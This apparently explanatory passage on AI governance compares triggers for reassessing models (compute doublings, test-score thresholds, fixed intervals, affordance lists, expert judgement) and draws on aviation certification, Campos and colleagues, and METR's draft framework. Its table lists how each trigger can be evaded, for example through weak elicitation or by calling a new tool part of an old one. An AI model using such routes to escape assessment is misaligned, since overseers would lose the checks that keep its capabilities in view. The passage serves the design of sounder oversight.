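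The change to MCAS is like giving an existing AI agent wider permissions after its safety tests. The feature keeps its name and might not appear on a list of new features, but the old assessment no longer covers what it can do. The developer's list of changes should therefore include revised limits on existing tools, such as how much an agent may spend or how long it may work without approval.

The case also shows a risk of self-assessment. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted for the agency while their employer was under pressure to deliver the aircraft. AI developers have even more discretion under their own frameworks, because no regulator delegates the decision to them or can take it back.

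Aviation's numerical safety target is harder to transfer to AI. Campos and colleagues cite the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures of less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers can estimate such rates from component tests and long operating records. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and attackers, unlike metal fatigue, adapt to safeguards. Campos and colleagues still recommend setting an explicit limit, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The estimate would be rough, but the developer could compare a change with it.

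### Four kinds of trigger

Developers can base a trigger on a number, a calendar, a list of affordances or expert judgement. Campos and colleagues recommend scheduling tests by both the relative change in effective compute and fixed time intervals. The intervals are meant to catch improvements made after training.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, suggests light tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each round of post-training, and before the developer gives a model new tools, opens it to new teams or uses it for significant internal operations. A full assessment follows when there is a material change in, for example, capabilities, affordances or the assumptions behind the earlier decision.

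The table applies several simple triggers to the invented example. The second row assumes that the company runs the biology test on every update and does a full assessment once the model's score is halfway from 60 to 75.

| Trigger | Cost | Easiest way to evade it | Can outsiders check it? | Date of assessment in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling of effective compute | Low | Improve the model with tools or scaffolds | Rarely, without training figures | Perhaps never |
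| Half the distance to the alert level | Low between full assessments | Use a test that misses the gain | Only if the developer publishes scores | April 1 |
| Every three months | Higher, even if little has changed | Launch just after an assessment | Yes, if the developer publishes the results | April 1 and July 1 |
| List of affordances | Depends on the number of launches | Call a new tool part of an old one | Usually, for public features | July 1 |
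| Expert judgement | Low | Call the change immaterial | Hardly ever | Any date, or never |

A compute trigger is easy to apply, but it could miss every step in the example if the updates involved little training. A trigger based on test scores is closer to the actual risk, but the developer chooses the test and how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities. Weak elicitation could therefore keep the score low even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat.

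A fixed interval is the easiest trigger to verify and the hardest to dispute. However, a three-month interval would not have prompted an assessment when the model reached 75 on June 1, and a busy team may do a worse assessment to meet a deadline, as Anthropic found with its own three-month rule. The list of affordances would have prompted an assessment for the browser but not for any of the five updates.

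Expert judgement is the only trigger in the table that could catch a danger nobody had anticipated, such as one created by combining two tools that are harmless on their own. It is also the easiest to skew, since the people who judge a change often work for the company that wants to launch it. METR's template reduces this problem by requiring light tests at defined points, but a full assessment still depends on whether someone judges the change to be "material".

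A developer could combine the strengths of these designs at moderate cost. It would run automated tests after every update and before adding any new tool, and add up the gains since the last full assessment. It would set a deadline for the next full assessment in case the automated tests miss something. Experts could order an assessment at any time, but could waive one only if they published their reasons. In the example, the company would run six rounds of automated tests and do a full assessment in April, when the model scored 69 and there was still time to improve the safeguards before it reached 75.
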